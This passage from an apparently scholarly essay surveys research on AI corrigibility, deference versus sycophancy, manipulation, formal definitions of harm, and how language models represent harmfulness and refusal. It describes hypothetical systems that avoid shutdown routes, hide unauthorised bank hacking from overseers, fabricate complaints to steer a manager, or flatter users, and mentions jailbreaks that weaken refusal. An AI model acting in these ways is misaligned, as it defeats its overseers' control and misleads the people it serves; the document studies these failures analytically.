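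Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty system calculates that continuing is better. Carey then makes the system obey the instruction automatically, which lets the human achieve an average of 0.9. But if the faulty system can reach its goal by a route where nobody can tell it to shut down, it takes that route.

This last system obeys every shutdown instruction it receives, so it would pass a test that changed only the instructions. But it isn't deferring, because it has kept the human's decision to shut it down from reaching it.

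### Rewarding deference for its own sake

One response to these problems is to give a system a reason to defer that does not depend on what it can learn from the human. This goal is usually called corrigibility, or openness to correction. In an influential 2015 paper, Soares and colleagues required that a corrigible system shut down when asked, not prevent people from asking, not bring about its own shutdown, and make sure that any systems it builds also shut down when asked. Otherwise it should pursue its ordinary goal.

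*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a system five separate scores for waiting for the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task well. Waiting scores +1, while acting without permission or switching itself off scores −1. The scores are weighted so that no amount of success at the task can make up for failing to wait.

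In the earlier example, if the human is wrong 90% of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 9 = −3 and acting is worth 2, so the robot in the off-switch game acts. Nayebi's system waits. Its reason for waiting does not weaken as it learns more, so in this respect it is closer to what Schauer means by deferring.

The example also shows that such deference can lead to bad outcomes. Nayebi proves that a system can be corrigible without being beneficial on average, and vice versa. His own system is beneficial if shutting it down does no harm on average and the human says no whenever she has reason to expect that the action would be worse than stopping. A human who is wrong 90% of the time does not meet the second condition.

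*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also keeps deference separate from what the system learns about people's interests. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed that machines should relate to people as a mother relates to her child. The paper models how a machine could learn to care about those its actions affect, but leaves the off switch out of the learned "care function", partly because an agent that treats its reward as given can have an incentive to disable the switch.

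In these models, "wait" is one of a few labelled moves, but a real assistant has to recognise what counts as leaving a decision to the manager. If it emails her a forty-page plan at midnight and starts work an hour later because she has not objected, it has waited in a sense, but she has not made a decision. Nayebi allows for systems that learn their scores from data, and proves that the probability of failure stays small if the errors in those scores are small. For a single decision, however, the proof requires the learned score to be nearly right in every possible situation, not just on average. He describes the remaining work as the ordinary machine-learning problem of collecting enough varied data and generalising from it. Whether that will succeed depends partly on what kind of concept deference is.

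### Concepts that depend on who holds them

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that an AI system would naturally form the concept of corrigibility. In an online discussion in 2024, he said he would not be surprised if a system had something like people's concept of an electron, because electrons are part of the world it has to predict. He expected much larger differences between AI and human concepts when a concept's boundaries depend on the inner workings of whoever holds it.

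Yudkowsky thinks corrigibility depends heavily on concepts that reflect how human minds work, and his example is "easy to understand". Whether people find a page of text easy depends on their minds, though they tend to treat it as a fact about the page. A system that experiences nothing like effort might instead sort problems by which of seven methods solves them, and have no category that corresponds to "easy". The example is relevant to corrigibility because a principal can correct a plan only if she can follow it.

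Another participant replied that predicting people also requires modelling what goes on inside them. Knowing the right answers to a mathematics test helps someone predict the mistakes students will make. Similarly, a system that predicts what people say and do would benefit from representing what they value and what they are trying to express, even when they express it badly.

This reply is persuasive for language models. Their training text is full of people saying they are confused, that an explanation helped, or that someone went over their heads. A model that could not anticipate these reactions would predict the text less well, whether or not it ever finds anything difficult itself. But the same participant saw little reason to expect a system's own goals to match the human values it represents. The reply therefore supports the claim that a system can have the concept of corrigibility,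 but leaves open whether the concept will govern its behavior.

Yudkowsky's argument is also stronger when a system has to apply the concept to unfamiliar cases. Text records what people have found easy to follow, but it contains few reactions to plans more complex than any human has made. A system would have to extend the concept to such plans, and two ways of extending it that match on every past case might give different answers for these plans.

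### Christiano's case for learning it, and Wei Dai's doubts

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was more optimistic that people could train a system to be corrigible, roughly meaning that it helps the user and keeps the user in control. In amplification, his proposed training scheme, a human breaks a difficult task into smaller ones and passes them to AI assistants. A new system learns to reproduce their combined work, then assists with harder tasks.

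Christiano hoped that corrigibility would have a "basin of attraction". A system that starts out corrigible enough would help people find and correct its remaining faults, so its designers would not need to get everything right at the start.

Christiano discussed corrigibility in replies to Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018). Wei Dai asks about an AI that, when told to make money, secretly hacks into its user's bank because it does not know that the user would object. Christiano regards this as a failure of competence, but says it would be a failure of corrigibility if the system concealed the hacking because it knew that the user would otherwise correct it. On this view, a system can misjudge what its user wants and remain corrigible, provided it does not try to escape correction.

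Christiano also thinks that whether a system stays open to correction can depend on the question it is designed to answer. A system that works out which behaviour is best according to its estimate of the user's values treats that estimate as settled, whereas one that works out what to do given that the estimate is only its best guess has a reason to check with the user. A system planning how to make toast should rate any step that stops the user from interfering as bad, even if that step produces toast quickly.

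Wei Dai worries that people cannot state most of what they know about being corrigible. He compares this to translation. A fluent translator relies on knowledge that she can use only when she sees a whole sentence in context, so she translates isolated fragments too literally. Similarly, a person who helps a user while keeping him in control forms a picture of the user, interprets his request and weighs it against his other interests, without being able to say exactly how.

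Christiano's scheme breaks tasks into small pieces partly for security, since a large and complicated input might manipulate the human who reads it. Wei Dai argues that small pieces do not convey the human's unspoken knowledge, but large ones risk corrupting the human, in which case the system learns a corrupted version of corrigibility. Consulting other people does not avoid this dilemma, because the same risks apply to them.

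Language models partly avoid this problem. In pretraining, they learn from complete conversations and stories, which carry much of the knowledge that isolated fragments would lose, and they cannot manipulate people whose words are already written. But when people later rate a model's own outputs, those outputs can mislead them. So language models may be well placed to learn the concept, but Wei Dai's worry still applies to the feedback meant to make them act on it.

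### Decisions that the system has shaped

A system can pass every test of deference described so far and still control what happens by controlling what its principal decides. Suppose the clinic's assistant wants Saturday operations and frightens the manager with invented complaints until she approves them. It would have kept Saturdays free if she had said no, so it still follows her decision, even though it made sure she would say yes. A useful account of deference therefore has to distinguish manipulating a principal from advising her.

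Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that people draw this distinction using a confused picture of the mind. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people say that Bob's will, not Ahmed's, was behind the press. They trace the action back to a person's free will and stop there, even though everyone's wants have causes, including hunger, upbringing and conversation. Byrnes infers that the better a system can predict people, the less sense it will make to the system to call some of their wants their own and others the result of manipulation.

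He adds that the words partly express approval. People tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. A persuasive person can therefore sincerely want never to manipulate anyone while thinking of everything he does as inspiration or leadership.

Byrnes considers and rejects several possible definitions. One compares what a person wants after talking to the AI with what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. A rule against such changes would forbid honest advice, because true information also changes what people want. Another definition requires the AI not to care what the person ends up wanting. Byrnes objects that good teachers care whether their students understand, and that changing someone's beliefs usually changes her wants too. An AI could also learn which kinds of influence people consider acceptable, but it might gradually change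 their standards and then meet the new ones.

The first commenter to reply to Byrnes argues that the concept may have a natural version. An intelligent system solves a large problem by dividing it into smaller ones. If the part working on one subproblem could take over the parts working on the others, the system would fail at complicated tasks. Any capable system must therefore have some way to prevent this, which might amount to a general notion of non-manipulation. Byrnes answers that people manage this by keeping the larger goal in the back of their minds. Someone drying a sweater for a party, for example, does not forget that she wants to look nice in it. The commenter responds that people do often get absorbed in a subgoal and lose sight of its purpose. The commenter gives a reason to look for a natural concept but does not say what the concept is.

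Byrnes is looking for a definition precise enough to restrain a very capable system that also has other strong goals, and he explicitly excludes language models. People use many concepts without such a definition. They agree that a patient who was threatened has not freely consented, but disagree about a patient who was deceived. A language model could learn to recognise clear cases of manipulation in the same way, and even a rough grasp would rule out the invented complaints. But a system looking for ways to get its principal's approval would have a reason to search for cases near the boundary, where its training is least reliable.

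### Training for corrigibility alone

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose training a model whose only overriding goal is to empower its principal to guide, correct and control it. Many other proposals combine corrigibility with other goals, which may give a model reasons to protect those goals from correction. A model with the single goal would try to preserve itself only so that it could serve its principal, and would stop trying when told to shut down. Like Christiano, Potham and Harms suggest that corrigibility may reinforce itself, because a corrigible model would try to get better at helping its principal control it.

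Their training examples show how demanding this is. In one, the principal tells the agent to throw away all the food in a pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. They label this a failure because the agent pursued something other than the principal's control. An agent that refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust also fails. An agent that closes a refrigerator door somebody left open succeeds, provided that it tells the principal. Closing the door keeps the principal's options open, because the principal can still warm the food later but could not restore it once it spoiled.

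Potham and Harms use an invented word, "anapartistic", for the quality they want. They report that models associate "corrigibility" with unhelpful ideas from pretraining, such as ethical reasoning and balancing the interests of several parties. Learning the word from ordinary text is not enough here, because the usage that models have absorbed differs from the one the researchers want. A new word taught through examples is meant to avoid the old associations, but it may do so only in part, since it is explained in ordinary words that have associations of their own.

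The paper is a research plan and reports no experimental results. Potham and Harms propose to train models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters and check whether corrigibility persists as models grow and undergo further training. In one planned test, a principal tells the model how to treat other people and later gives a conflicting instruction, to see whether the model follows the new one. This would test whether the model's behaviour depends on the principal's current decision. The test would also need conflicting instructions from someone other than the principal, to rule out that the model simply follows the latest message.

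A model that passed would still offer little protection to third parties. A fully corrigible version of Alice's photo agent might warn her that her friends had not agreed, but it would post the pictures if she insisted. Potham and Harms recommend screening principals, making them legally liable, and adding technical limits that block some harmful actions even if the principal orders them. Those limits would have to come from outside the model's single goal, because including them would give the model more than one goal.

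### Deference and sycophancy

A language model is sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear, for instance by agreeing with a false claim that it would otherwise reject. Sycophancy can look like deference because the model goes along with someone else in both cases. The difference is that a deferential assistant would tell the manager that Saturday operations will probably lose money and still book them once she has decided to go ahead, whereas a sycophantic one would tell her to expect a profit because she seems to want one.

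Sycophancy also makes deference less useful. In the file example, an assistant that truthfully reported its code and then let the woman decide achieved an average of 2. A sycophantic assistant would always tell her that the code suits her computer, because that is what she wants to hear. If she believed it, she would approve every time, and the average would fall to 0.5. The assistant would still do whatever she decided, but she would lack the information she needed to decide well.

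To distinguish deference from sycophancy, researchers could vary what a user believes separately from what she decides. A deferential assistant would adjust its actions to her decision but keep the same factual judgement, whereas a sycophantic one would adjust its stated judgement to her opinion, even if she had not asked it to do anything.

Some evidence suggests that models represent sycophantic and genuine agreement differently. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internal activity when it went along with a user's false claim and when it agreed with a true one. They found separate directions in the activity for the two kinds of agreement and a third for flattering praise. Adjusting the activity along one of these directions strengthened or weakened the corresponding behaviour with little effect on the others. The pattern held across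 several model families.

One kind of agreement involved false claims and the other true ones, so part of the difference may reflect how the models represent truth rather than why they agree. The experiment also used claims about facts, whereas deference to a principal concerns decisions about what to do. A closer test would use cases where the model considers the principal's decision mistaken. It would compare the model's activity in two situations, one where it complies but says the decision is mistaken and one where it complies and pretends to agree.

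## Harm: its definition and how language models represent it

Deference to a principal does not protect third parties, so developers also train language models to avoid causing harm. Unlike consent and deference, harm can occur without anyone deciding anything. A patient may never find out that a drug harmed her, and the doctor who prescribed it may have meant well.

### The comparative account and its difficulties

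According to the counterfactual comparative account of harm, as Carlson formulates it, x harms y if y would otherwise have been better off. Philosophers have found cases where this account seems to give the wrong answer.

Some of these cases involve pre-emption, in which one cause brings about an outcome just before another would have. The philosopher Ben Bradley imagines that Batman dies of a heart attack and that a flaming cannonball hits his body a millisecond later. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so he would have been no better off. The account therefore implies that the heart attack did not harm him, which is hard to believe.

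The account also does not easily distinguish harm from a failure to benefit. Suppose Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin is worse off than he would have been with the clubs, yet Batman does not seem to have harmed him.

Whether we judge that Batman harms Robin by keeping the golf clubs depends on what Robin could expect. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) extend the example so that Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and Batman has bought him clubs at the start of every season. It then sounds plausible that keeping the clubs harms Robin. Similarly, many Americans would say that a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter, but in a European country where nobody expects a tip, the same conduct harms no one. The waiter misses out on the same money in both places, so only the baseline for judging harm differs.

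Text is a good source for baselines of this kind, because people write a great deal about tips, promises and duties of care, but it is less useful for establishing what would have happened to a particular person.

Bradley concluded that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-defined concepts. Beckers and colleagues reply that lawmakers cannot wait for a replacement. For example, the proposal for the European Union's AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times. They add that autonomous systems, unlike people, have no informal understanding of harm and so need a formal definition.

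### Two formal definitions

Two groups published such definitions in 2022. Both use causal models, which consist of variables and equations for how each variable depends on its causes. To work out what would have happened if someone had acted differently, one changes the value of the variable for the action and recalculates everything that depends on it.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, which the person asking about harm has to specify. Let U be how well off the affected person actually is, and U* how well off she would have been under the default action. Since U* is usually uncertain, they average over its possible values, given everything known about the case:

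harm = E[max(0, U* − U)].

Cases where she would have been worse off under the default action add nothing to the harm but count towards the benefit, E[max(0, U − U*)]. Before anyone knows the outcome, an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its expected utility minus that of the default action.

Batman does no harm by keeping his clubs if the default is that he keeps them, because his action matches the default. But when a customer has already paid for clubs, the natural default is that the shop assistant hands them over, so withholding them does harm.

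Beckers and colleagues use a default level of welfare instead of a default action. On their definition, an event harms someone if she ends up below that level and the event, rather than some alternative, caused her to end up there rather than somewhere better. They use Halpern's technical definition of "cause", which allows certain other facts to be held as they actually were when we ask what would have happened without the event. The cannonball did not kill Batman, since he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

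Richens and colleagues deal with pre-emption by letting whoever is assessing the harm choose which causal paths to count. Suppose a thief steals a man's golf clubs moments before a second thief would have taken them. The first theft's total harm is zero, because the man would have lost the clubs anyway, but its direct harm, which ignores the first thief's effect on the second, is the loss of the clubs.

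Richens and colleagues argue that no single rule for choosing paths fits every case. A pickpocket who takes one dollar from a man, and so prevents another pickpocket from taking two, seems to harm the man. Someone who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture arguably does not harm him, even though the same equations describe both cases. Beckers and colleagues object that the freedom to choose paths lets a modeller tailor the result. Richens and colleagues answer that the questioner has to specify what she wants to know, just as a researcher testing a drug has to choose what to compare it with.

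Another objection concerns default actions. A doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare reaction far worse than her illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor did no harm, a conclusion Beckers and colleagues find absurd. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and need not be the recommended action. To learn whether the drug harmed the patient, one should compare it with no treatment.

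They also offer a counterexample to the rival definition. A soldier is drowning while two enemy marksmen watch. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer does not attempt a rescue, and the second marksman kills the soldier. If one holds fixed that the first marksman did not fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed him, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

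People who share a definition of harm can still disagree about which alternatives to include. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path and steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. Doing nothing would have injured him more severely. If those were the only options, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, a label they reserve for cases where the alternative would have been no worse for him. Bob claims he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him provided that alerting him counts as an option, and a record of the crash can't settle whether it should.

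### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues use a medical example to show that harm cannot be determined from outcomes alone. Half the patients with a certain disease survive without treatment. Treatment A saves 60% of those who would have died and has no effect on the others. Treatment B cures 80% of all patients but kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction, which is equally common among those who would have survived untreated and those who would have died. Out of 100 patients, 80 survive with either treatment, but B kills 10 who would have survived untreated, while A kills none.

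| Without treatment | With treatment | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | Survives | 50 | 40 |
| Survives | Dies | 0 | 10 |
| Dies | Survives | 30 | 40 |
| Dies | Dies | 20 | 10 |

Of 100 patients, 80 survive with either treatment A or treatment B. However, B kills ten who would have lived without it, while A kills none. If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for A and 0.1 for B. The expected benefit is 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which equals the rise in survival from 50% to 80%.

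A randomised trial would not reveal the difference, because survival would be 50% without treatment and 80% with either treatment. No patient can both take a treatment and go without it, so the trial measures only these overall rates, which are consistent with any harm from 0 to 20%. The harm is 0 if everyone who dies under treatment would have died anyway, and 20% if they would all have lived without it. A statistician who assumed that a patient's outcome with treatment is unrelated to the outcome without it would estimate the harm at 20% × 50% = 10% for both treatments, which is right for B and wrong for A.

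The same problem arises in individual cases. Suppose the clinic's assistant reads that a patient took B and died. Of every 100 patients, 20 have this record, and ten of those 20 would have lived untreated, so the assistant has at best a 50% chance of judging correctly whether B left her worse off. An autopsy could confirm that the allergic reaction killed her, but not that she would have survived the disease untreated. A test for whatever makes some patients resistant to the disease would help more.

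Ten of the patients whom B kills would have died of the disease anyway. They are in Batman's position, because the reaction killed them before the disease could. The formula above does not count them as harmed. The definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* does, if the default is survival and the causal model distinguishes death from the reaction from death from the disease. On those assumptions, it puts the harm from B at 20 patients instead of ten.

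The choice of baseline can also make A look harmful. Of the 20 patients who die under A, 16 would have survived under B, because only a fifth of them are allergic to B. Likewise, 16 of the 20 who die under B would have survived under A. If each patient's outcome is compared with the better alternative for that patient, the two treatments therefore do equal harm. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), in which Beckers, Chockler and Halpern extend their definition to amounts of harm, permits this comparison, and Richens and colleagues criticise it for this. They point out that doctors usually call a drug less effective for some patients, not harmful to them, when another drug would have worked better for those patients.

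Treatments A and B both have a survival rate of 0.8, so a system that chooses by survival rate alone has no reason to prefer A. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting λ times the expected harm from each treatment's survival rate, where λ measures how much the system should avoid harm. The expected harm is 0 for A and 0.1 for B, so A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.8 − 0.1λ. The system therefore prefers A whenever λ is positive.

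Giving deaths under B a lower score than deaths under A works only while the drugs keep acting in the same way. Suppose the manufacturers change both drugs so that A now causes the allergic reactions and B does not, while the survival rates stay the same. The system will still choose A, even after retraining, because the scores and the survival data have not changed.

Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They call an objective "factual" if it depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome. Scores learned from human feedback are included. Under mild assumptions, every factual objective will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in how actions lead to outcomes. The theorem doesn't show that such a change is likely, and it applies to what a system maximises, not to what it can represent. A language model might learn from medical writing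 how the two drugs work, and so represent the fact that one of them kills people who would otherwise have lived.

Penalising risk is no substitute for penalising harm. In another of their examples, a woman has invested $80, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her assistant program can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80. A program that penalises variable returns never makes the trade, because the trade leaves the return as variable as before. It changes the size of the investment or cancels it instead. A program that penalises harm compares each action with leaving the investment alone, and by that comparison the trade can only help. It makes the trade if its λ is above about 12, and otherwise multiplies the investment by 20.

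Richens and colleagues also applied their method to trial data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. They estimated that a lower dose could cut the harm by 90% while reducing the drug's effect by only 2%. These figures depend on a model of how the same patient would respond to different doses, which the trials could not measure directly.

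### Harmfulness and refusal inside language models

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about harm, so the claim that autonomous systems lack an informal understanding of it may not apply to them. But according to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), a system's behaviour is only an approximate guide to its beliefs about the harm its decisions cause. A chatbot that refuses to help with a burglary, for example, may represent burglary as harmful, or it may only have learned to refuse such requests.

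Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for the difference inside the instruction-trained versions of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama2, Llama3 and Qwen2. They read each model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent a token in its context at successive layers. They read them at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the formatting markers that follow it, just before the model begins its reply. The hidden states at both positions can draw on the whole instruction.

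At each position, the researchers separately averaged the hidden states for harmful instructions that a model had refused and for harmless ones that it had accepted. They then checked which average was closer to the hidden states for instructions that the model had handled wrongly. At the end of the instruction, the harmful ones that the model had accepted mostly resembled the other harmful instructions, and the harmless ones that it had refused resembled the other harmless instructions. After the formatting markers, they instead resembled instructions that had received the same response.

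The researchers next calculated a direction for harmfulness from the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless instructions at the first position. They calculated a direction for refusal in the same way, using refused and accepted instructions at the second position. In Llama2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

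Adding either direction to a model's hidden states could make it refuse harmless requests. In Llama3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. A model might refuse because it represents the request as harmful or because something triggers a refusal directly, so these results do not show that the two directions do different things.

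To separate these possibilities, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" if it could and "No" if not. A model that judges a request harmful normally refuses it, but here it should answer "Certainly". When the researchers added the harmfulness direction to a harmless request, the model began to change its answer from "No" to "Certainly". When they added the refusal direction, it generally still answered "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

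Refusal is a model's own behaviour, which developers can train by rewarding or penalising particular replies, while the harmfulness of a request depends on what could happen to other people. If the models had represented only refusal, their apparent concern about harm might have been just a habit of declining certain requests. The inverted question is good evidence that they also have a representation that affects their judgements about harm, separately from whether they refuse.

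The two representations can also conflict. A model may refuse to explain how to "kill the lights" in a room even though its hidden states resemble those for harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues found that some ways of bypassing a model's safeguards weakened the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place. Training a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. In such cases, the model seems to apply the concept of harm correctly, but the concept does not determine its reply.

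The evidence for this description varies between models. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to classify harmful requests that the models had accepted. It labelled 93.9% of them as harmful in Llama2, but only 59.3% in Llama3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. It labelled the rest as harmless, which suggests that the models had misjudged them. The researchers note that their dividing line between harmful and harmless may not be the best one, so these percentages are rough.

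*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) extends the research to other models. With a similar inverted question, adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of answers in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a smaller share in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. About 85% of the harmfulness direction lay outside the part of the models' activity associated with broad moral categories, so it represented more than general moral disapproval. In a comparison of four models, refusal depended on harm in two and on broad moral content in one, while the results for the fourth did not distinguish between harm and broad moral content.

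Zhao and colleagues' three models are much smaller than today's leading systems, and the larger systems may represent harm differently. The harmful requests came from public test sets whose creators had already decided what counted as harmful, and the harmless ones came mostly from a set of ordinary instructions. The direction therefore reflects those judgements. What a model can learn about harm from such labels is a separate question.

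The requests also identify no particular victim. "Harmful" here, like "harmless" when it describes a chatbot's answer, does not specify who would be worse off, or compared with what. A model could separate the two sets of requests by recognising typical subjects such as weapons and fraud. The phrase about killing the lights shows that the model does more than react to violent words, but it can distinguish a light from a person without comparing anyone's life with how it would otherwise have gone. If two instructions differed only in whether they named treatment A or treatment B, such a model would probably classify them as equally medical and equally harmless, unless it also worked out what each treatment does.

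### Who did what to whom

To represent harm as a relation, a system has to track who harms whom. The sentences "The nurse harmed the visitor" and "The visitor harmed the nurse" contain the same words but describe different victims. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether predicting words is enough to teach models this distinction. They used BERT and GPT2-Small, which have just over 100 million parameters each, and Llama 2 and Persimmon, which have 7 and 8 billion. None of these versions had been trained with human feedback.

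In the first experiment, the researchers wrote 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author." They changed each one either to the passive, "The author was saved by the lawyer", which keeps the roles, or to "The author saved the lawyer", which reverses them. They chose nouns so that either person could plausibly have done the saving. They then compared the hidden states at a token that could draw on the whole sentence.

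In all four models, the original sentence was closer on average to the one with reversed roles than to the passive one. The models' representations thus reflected grammatical form more than who had saved whom. When 117 students rated how similar the sentences were, they rated the passive one as closer to the original on average, although nobody had told them to pay attention to the roles.

A small part of the hidden states might still have contained information about roles. To check, Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, in 12 grammatical forms, such as "It was the milk that the man gave to the woman." They trained a simple classifier on ten of the forms to tell whether two sentences had the same giver and recipient, then tested it on the other two forms. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, and most results were below 0.6. The best layer, in GPT2-Small, did somewhat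 better on average, but its accuracy ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which forms were tested.

The researchers had more success with attention heads, the components that determine how much each word's representation draws on other words. They tested these only in BERT, where words can draw on later words as well as earlier ones. Using the best of its 144 heads, they could identify the giver with an accuracy of 0.79, and the result was about the same however much the two sentences differed in grammar. In this head, the verb generally gave more weight to the giver than to the recipient, wherever they stood in the sentence. About 70% of people had rated sentences with the same roles as more similar, but this is only a rough comparison because they were judging similarity rather than identifying the giver.

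So at least one of these models could extract who did what to whom, but the information had little influence on the hidden states that summarised a sentence. Zhao and colleagues also found the harmfulness direction in hidden states at the end of an instruction, so the direction could indicate that an instruction involves harm while carrying little information about who would suffer it. But the two experiments used different models and tasks, and a chatbot can still use the individual words when it answers a question about the victim. Denning and colleagues add that human feedback or a different design might lead models to give roles more weight, and that more complex classifiers might find information that theirs missed.

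A model also needs more than the roles in a sentence to identify the victim. In "The visitor sent the surgeon away", the visitor acts on the surgeon, but the person harmed is the blind patient waiting for an operation, whom the sentence does not mention. To identify her, a model has to infer what the surgeon would otherwise have done.

### Judgements about victims

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tests models for the virtuous victim effect, the tendency to rate someone's moral character more highly because another person has wronged her. On a nine-point scale, being a victim raised the rating by 0.5 points for DeepSeek V3.1, which was close to the effect in people, and by 1.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. People also tend to give less credit to a victim who had earlier consented to something related, but none of the models did. The models therefore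 respond to whether a person is a victim and do not simply copy human bias. But the ratings only measure judgments of character, and a model could rate a victim's character highly without being able to tell whether she was worse off than she would have been if no one had wronged her.

Models' judgements also depend on how someone tells the story. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models blamed a narrator more when researchers added self-criticism to the narrator's account of a conflict. Adding self-justification made models sceptical and tended to backfire. Presenting the narrator as a repeated victim was the most effective way to move blame to the other party. Some of these shifts may be reasonable, since a person who admits a pattern of bad behaviour has supplied new evidence. But a model that relies on such cues may misjudge a case in which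 the victim apologises and the person who harmed her complains.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) describes a way to compare a model's judgements of harm with its conduct. The researchers have a model compare pairs of harms, such as threatening to reveal a person's minor embarrassing mistake and threatening to reveal a private affair, and use its answers to estimate how severe it considers each harm. They then put the model in situations where pursuing its assigned goal conflicts with avoiding one of these harms.

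In some of these situations, the model acts as an agent, using tools over several steps. One version states the facts and the harm an action would cause, while another states only the facts, so the model has to infer the harm. If a model avoids the harm in the first version but causes it in the second, it has probably failed to recognise what its action would do to someone. If it causes the harm in both, despite having ranked it as severe, it more likely failed to act on its judgement.

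## What rater labels and written rules teach about harmlessness

Companies that build chatbots usually want them to give "helpful and harmless" answers. Pretraining does not teach a model to prefer such answers, so developers do this afterwards, either by having people label the model's answers or by writing down what it should avoid. Harmlessness concerns the people an answer might affect, who usually take no part in the training.

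### Who did the labelling

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic reported that they recruited most of their raters from US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Early on, about 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the data. The researchers did not select raters for agreement with the researchers or with each other. They read samples of the workers' conversations with the model and kept those who wrote well, expecting that they would also judge well.

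To collect harmlessness data, the researchers asked workers to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery or using abusive language. At each turn, the model offered two responses. The worker picked the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from there. The researchers later trained the model to favour the responses that the workers had not picked. The first batch contained 42,000 of these comparisons, plus 44,000 from separate conversations in which workers asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest response.

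The researchers did not tell the workers what "harmful" meant. They wrote that their goal was "not to define or prescribe" its meaning, and they hoped that a variety of workers would make up for the lack of a definition.

The workers were poorly placed to judge harm from experience. Each played a user, but the robbery and its victims were imaginary. Abusive language was a partial exception because reading it could upset the workers, as the researchers warned them. Even then, the workers had tried to provoke the abuse, unlike a user who is insulted after asking for a recipe.

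### What the comparisons recorded

Workers judged each response against the model's other response. If both explained how to rob a bank, the vaguer one still counted as less harmful. The labels could therefore teach the model which of two answers was worse without teaching it whether either was acceptable. Bai and colleagues thought their method explored bad behaviour thoroughly but was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour, because workers steered each conversation towards the worse response.

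The labels also left out how serious a harm was. Workers could say how strongly they preferred one response, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally. They then trained a reward model to give each response a score. If two scores differ by Δ, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response is

1/(1 + e^(−Δ)).

Suppose 99% of raters consider a slur worse than a polite reply, but only 90% notice that one recommended drug dose is more dangerous than another. The formula gives a score difference of about 4.6 (ln 99) for the slur and 2.2 (ln 9) for the dose. The slur receives the larger penalty even though the dose might kill someone, because the scores reflect how reliably raters agree, and people may agree most about harms that are easy to spot.

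In this project, Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time on about 320 comparisons of both kinds, when guessing would have produced 50%. This figure has several possible explanations. Perhaps each comparison had a right answer, and each person independently found it about 75.5% of the time. Two such people would agree with probability 0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 0.63. Or perhaps 26% of the comparisons were obvious and people chose at random on the rest, which gives 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.63.

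Collecting more labels would help in the first situation, because individual mistakes would cancel out. In the second, there would be nothing more to learn from the unclear comparisons. A lasting difference of opinion between groups could produce the same figure. In that case, more labels would only show which opinion was more common among the people hired.

One result somewhat supports the first explanation. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, which would be expected if training on many people's choices had averaged out their individual mistakes. But Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative. They had also tried hiring workers from other countries and found the data worse on spot checks, though they did not study this systematically. It is hard to tell from a spot check whether a rater was careless or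 had an unfamiliar view of what is harmful.

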